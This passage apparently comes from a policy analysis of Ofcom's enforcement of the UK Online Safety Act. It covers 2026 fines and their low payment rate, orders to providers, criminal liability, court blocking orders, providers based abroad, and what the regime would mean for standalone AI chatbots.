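| March 2026 | 4chan | £450,000 for age checks; £50,000 for its risk assessment; £20,000 for its terms of service | No |
| May 2026 | Provider of a suicide forum | £950,000 for breaches of the illegal content duties | No |
| May 2026 | Youngtek Solutions | £500,000 for age checks; £100,000 for withholding information | No |
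| June 2026 | First Time Videos | £80,000 for age checks | Apparently |
| July 2026 | Provider of Fapello | £600,000 for age checks; £30,000 for withholding information | No |
| September 2026 | Another pornography provider | £700,000 for age checks; £30,000 for withholding information | No |

These fines on ten providers total almost £6.9 million. One decision can contain several fines, and Griffiths counted 31 fines on 11 providers by 6 October. Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a reply dated 18 August, reports £6.1 million in fines on nine overseas companies by the end of June. The table lists eight providers and about £5.5 million for that period, so Ofcom must have fined the missing one about £600,000. Ofcom does not appear to have announced any new fines between October and early December.

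Missing age checks account for about four-fifths of the value of the fines in the table. The largest fine, on 8579 LLC, was for this failure (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of Communications fined 8579 LLC GBP 1.4 million*, 2026). It was only 7.5% of the £18 million that Ofcom can impose on even the smallest provider. Antoniou sees the February decisions on Kick and 8579 LLC as a decisive move from checking compliance to punishing failures (*Ofcom escalates Online Safety Act enforcement with new fines over age-assurance failures*, 2026).

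Fines for breaching the illegal content duties total just over £1 million, nearly all of it from the suicide forum. None of the ten providers runs a conversational chatbot or a large social network, so these fines give little indication of how much Ofcom would fine a major AI company.

### Was there only one fine of £55,000?

By 18 March 2026 Ofcom had fined at least five providers a total of about £3.4 million, and the next day it fined 4chan another £520,000. According to Hansard, Baroness Kidron told the Lords on 18 March that enforcement of the Act by civil penalty had so far produced "one fine of £55,000", which was wrong as a count of the fines Ofcom had imposed.

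It was probably right about the fines that providers had paid. In March, the £55,000 that Itai Tech had paid in Ofcom fines appears to have been all the money raised by fines under the Act. Griffiths reported in October that only two providers had paid, £135,000 between them. The remaining £80,000 is exactly the fine on First Time Videos, which Ofcom did not impose until June.

Peers could not easily have checked this. In an April reply, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom refused to say how many fines providers had paid because it considered that the law prohibited disclosure. The published accounts are also misleading. Ofcom's *Section 400 Licence Fees and Penalties Accounts* (2026) list £1.1 million in penalties received under the heading "Online Safety" for the year to March 2026. But they list £1.9 million under that heading for the previous year, when Ofcom had not yet fined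 anyone under the Act, so the heading appears to include fines under the older rules for video-sharing platforms.

Providers have therefore paid less than 2% of what Ofcom has fined them. The fines may still have had an effect, because some companies have changed their sites without paying. Youngtek introduced age checks after the period covered by its fine, and Ofcom (2026) reported that the provider it fined in September had done so too. It is hard to know how much the fines contributed, since these companies also risked Ofcom getting their sites blocked.

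### Orders to change a service

Ofcom only has to show a breach to order a provider to take specific steps, but it must state those steps and set a deadline for them.

Ofcom has used this power several times. It gave 4chan two weeks to carry out a proper risk assessment, rewrite its terms of service and introduce age checks. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) treats this as a sign that Ofcom is willing to set short deadlines. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum and its compliance with duties* (2025) reports that the forum's provider also had about two weeks to adopt measures from Ofcom's codes on moderation, reporting and complaints, or suitable alternatives.

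For a chatbot, an order could matter more than a fine. Two weeks should be enough to switch off an image generator or add a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it properly. Ofcom could require a shutdown or filter immediately and allow longer for retraining.

### When individuals can face prosecution

The Online Safety Act makes it an offence to ignore an information notice without a reasonable excuse, to give Ofcom information known to be false, or to destroy evidence it has asked for. Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answers. If the company commits an offence, that manager can also be guilty if they did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The most serious of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

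In practice, Ofcom has responded to missing information with civil fines. For Fapello, it did not have the provider's legal name, which would make a prosecution very difficult. Ofcom's *Confirmation decision* (2026) orders the provider to name whoever controls the service, with a penalty of £200 for each day it fails to do so.

Criminal liability for failing to protect users is narrower. A company commits this offence only if it receives a confirmation decision and, without a reasonable excuse, disobeys an order in it that concerns certain duties, mainly those on children's safety and child sexual abuse material. Its officers can then be liable too if they consented to the offence, connived at it or allowed it through neglect. A poor risk assessment or ineffective filters alone do not make a manager criminally liable. SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety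 Act* likewise describes criminal liability as confined to a narrow set of cases. The suicide forum was not one of them, although campaigners link it to more than 130 UK deaths.

The 2026 Act added intimate images to this list. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) explains that anyone who receives a confirmation decision commits an offence if they fail to comply with its requirements on intimate images, such as removing them within 48 hours. The firm calls this personal criminal liability, but Ofcom normally addresses its decisions to a company, so an executive would usually be liable only as one of the company's officers.

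This offence is much easier to justify than the ones Kidron proposed for chatbots, because nobody can commit it by accident. A company knows what Ofcom has ordered and has had a chance to argue against it. But the offence does not protect the first victims, since it cannot arise until Ofcom has completed an investigation, which may take a year or more. Ofcom does not appear to have prosecuted anyone under any of these provisions.

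### Cutting off a service

Ofcom can ask a court for two kinds of order, which it calls business disruption measures, against other companies that deal with a provider. A service restriction order can require payment companies, advertisers or search engines to stop working with the service. An access restriction order can require internet providers or app stores to block it in the UK.

To obtain a service restriction order, Ofcom must show that the provider has broken a duty and is still breaking it. It must also show a further reason, such as that the provider has ignored a confirmation decision or that the risk of harm to people in the UK is too great to wait for one. To obtain an access restriction order, it must also show that cutting off payments or advertising has not prevented, or would not prevent, significant harm to people in the UK. The court must consider whether the order is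 proportionate and how it would affect others, such as people who use the site lawfully.

Both orders also have interim versions, for cases too urgent to wait for the end of an investigation. For an interim order, Ofcom has to show that a breach is likely.

Ofcom does not appear to have obtained any of these orders. It came close with the suicide forum, which had blocked UK visitors in July 2025, but Ofcom found the block unreliable. That November, the charity Samaritans showed that people in the UK could reach the forum through a copy at another address, and registered users could still log in without a VPN (software that can disguise a user's location). In May 2026, Ofcom fined the provider and announced that it was preparing to apply to the court. The forum then closed the login route, and in July Ofcom concluded that it no longer had grounds for an order because there was no continuing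 breach.

Even so, most people in the UK can no longer open the forum, which is what a court order would have achieved. Major search engines have also removed their links to it without a court order. But anyone using a VPN can still read the forum's guides to suicide, and the provider could remove the block at any time. Ofcom considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the provider did so, but the Act does not allow one.

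In October, Griffiths suggested several changes to the law, including two that would address weaknesses the forum has exposed. One would let a court make an order in advance against a service that has blocked UK users but could easily readmit them. The other would let Ofcom extend an order to copies of a site without going back to court.

Griffiths also suggested allowing these orders when a provider has complied but not paid its fine. This could be effective against a pornography site that has introduced age checks and still earns money from British visitors. But it would do little to a service that has already left the UK, and it would cut adults off from a lawful site to collect a debt.

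### Providers outside the UK

The suicide forum's provider is based in the United States and had blocked most British visitors. Ofcom found that the Act still covered the forum because it had links with the UK, since registered users could get in and its content presented a material risk of significant harm to people in the UK.

The Act does not regulate what a service does for users outside the UK. RPC notes that a platform can comply by applying separate controls to UK users. A chatbot company could use a stricter filter for people in the UK, or withdraw from the UK, as Itai Tech did.

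4chan disputes that the UK can regulate it. In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in the United States, claiming that the Act violated Americans' free speech rights, according to TechRound's *Ofcom issues first fine under the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom still fined 4chan that October and again in March. City AM's *‘Here’s a picture of a hamster’* reports that 4chan ridiculed the second decision and indicated that it did not intend to pay.

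An American judgment in the forums' favour would not cancel the fines under UK law, but it would make them even harder to collect in the United States. Collection there is already difficult because courts have traditionally refused to enforce another country's penalties, and most US states' laws on foreign judgments exclude fines.

Ofcom is also unlikely to get much political help in the United States. Smith writes that politicians there see British and European online safety laws as overreaching into other countries. This matters more for chatbots than for most services because many of the largest AI companies are American.

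If a provider has assets in the UK, Ofcom can obtain a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs to seize them. If the provider has no UK assets, Ofcom has to find assets abroad, identify someone it can serve with legal papers and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Griffiths said that some providers had set themselves up to avoid enforcement, for instance by registering in countries that require companies to disclose very little.

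Ofcom has been slow to start recovering unpaid fines. In a reply dated 9 July, *Freedom of Information request* (2026), it said that it had not begun civil recovery proceedings over any fine under the Act and had no policy on recovering unpaid ones. By October, it had begun work on collecting every overdue fine, according to Griffiths.

The low rate of payment partly reflects the companies Ofcom chose to pursue first. Most were small, high-risk services based overseas, and Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more often because they tend to have UK assets. That is plausible and suggests that fines would work reasonably well against the companies behind the best-known assistants, though they would work badly against a small companion app run from abroad by people who hide their names. Such an app depends on subscriptions, and the payment companies that process them usually have UK business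 to protect, so an order to those companies may be the most effective sanction.

### What would change for standalone chatbots

The provider of a standalone chatbot that generates pornographic images can already face fines, orders to take steps and court orders if it does not check users' ages. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications fined First Time Videos GBP 80,000* (2026) records a fine under section 81 of the Act, which would also apply to such a chatbot. A chatbot's developer can also commit an offence by withholding information when Ofcom asks it for evidence about another company.

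No sanctions for breaking illegal content duties can apply until ministers make the regulations. Ministers will also need to ensure that the definition of qualifying worldwide revenue includes income from AI services. Otherwise, an AI company earning billions from a standalone chatbot could argue that none of that money counts and that the maximum fine is £18 million.

Ministers also have to decide which orders it should be a crime to disobey. Suppose Ofcom orders the provider of the companion app in the earlier example to stop the app encouraging users to commit suicide, and the provider ignores the order. If ministers copied the existing rules, Ofcom could fine the provider and ask a court to block the app. But the provider's managers would commit no offence by disobeying, because the app is only for adults and the order does not concern child abuse material or intimate images.
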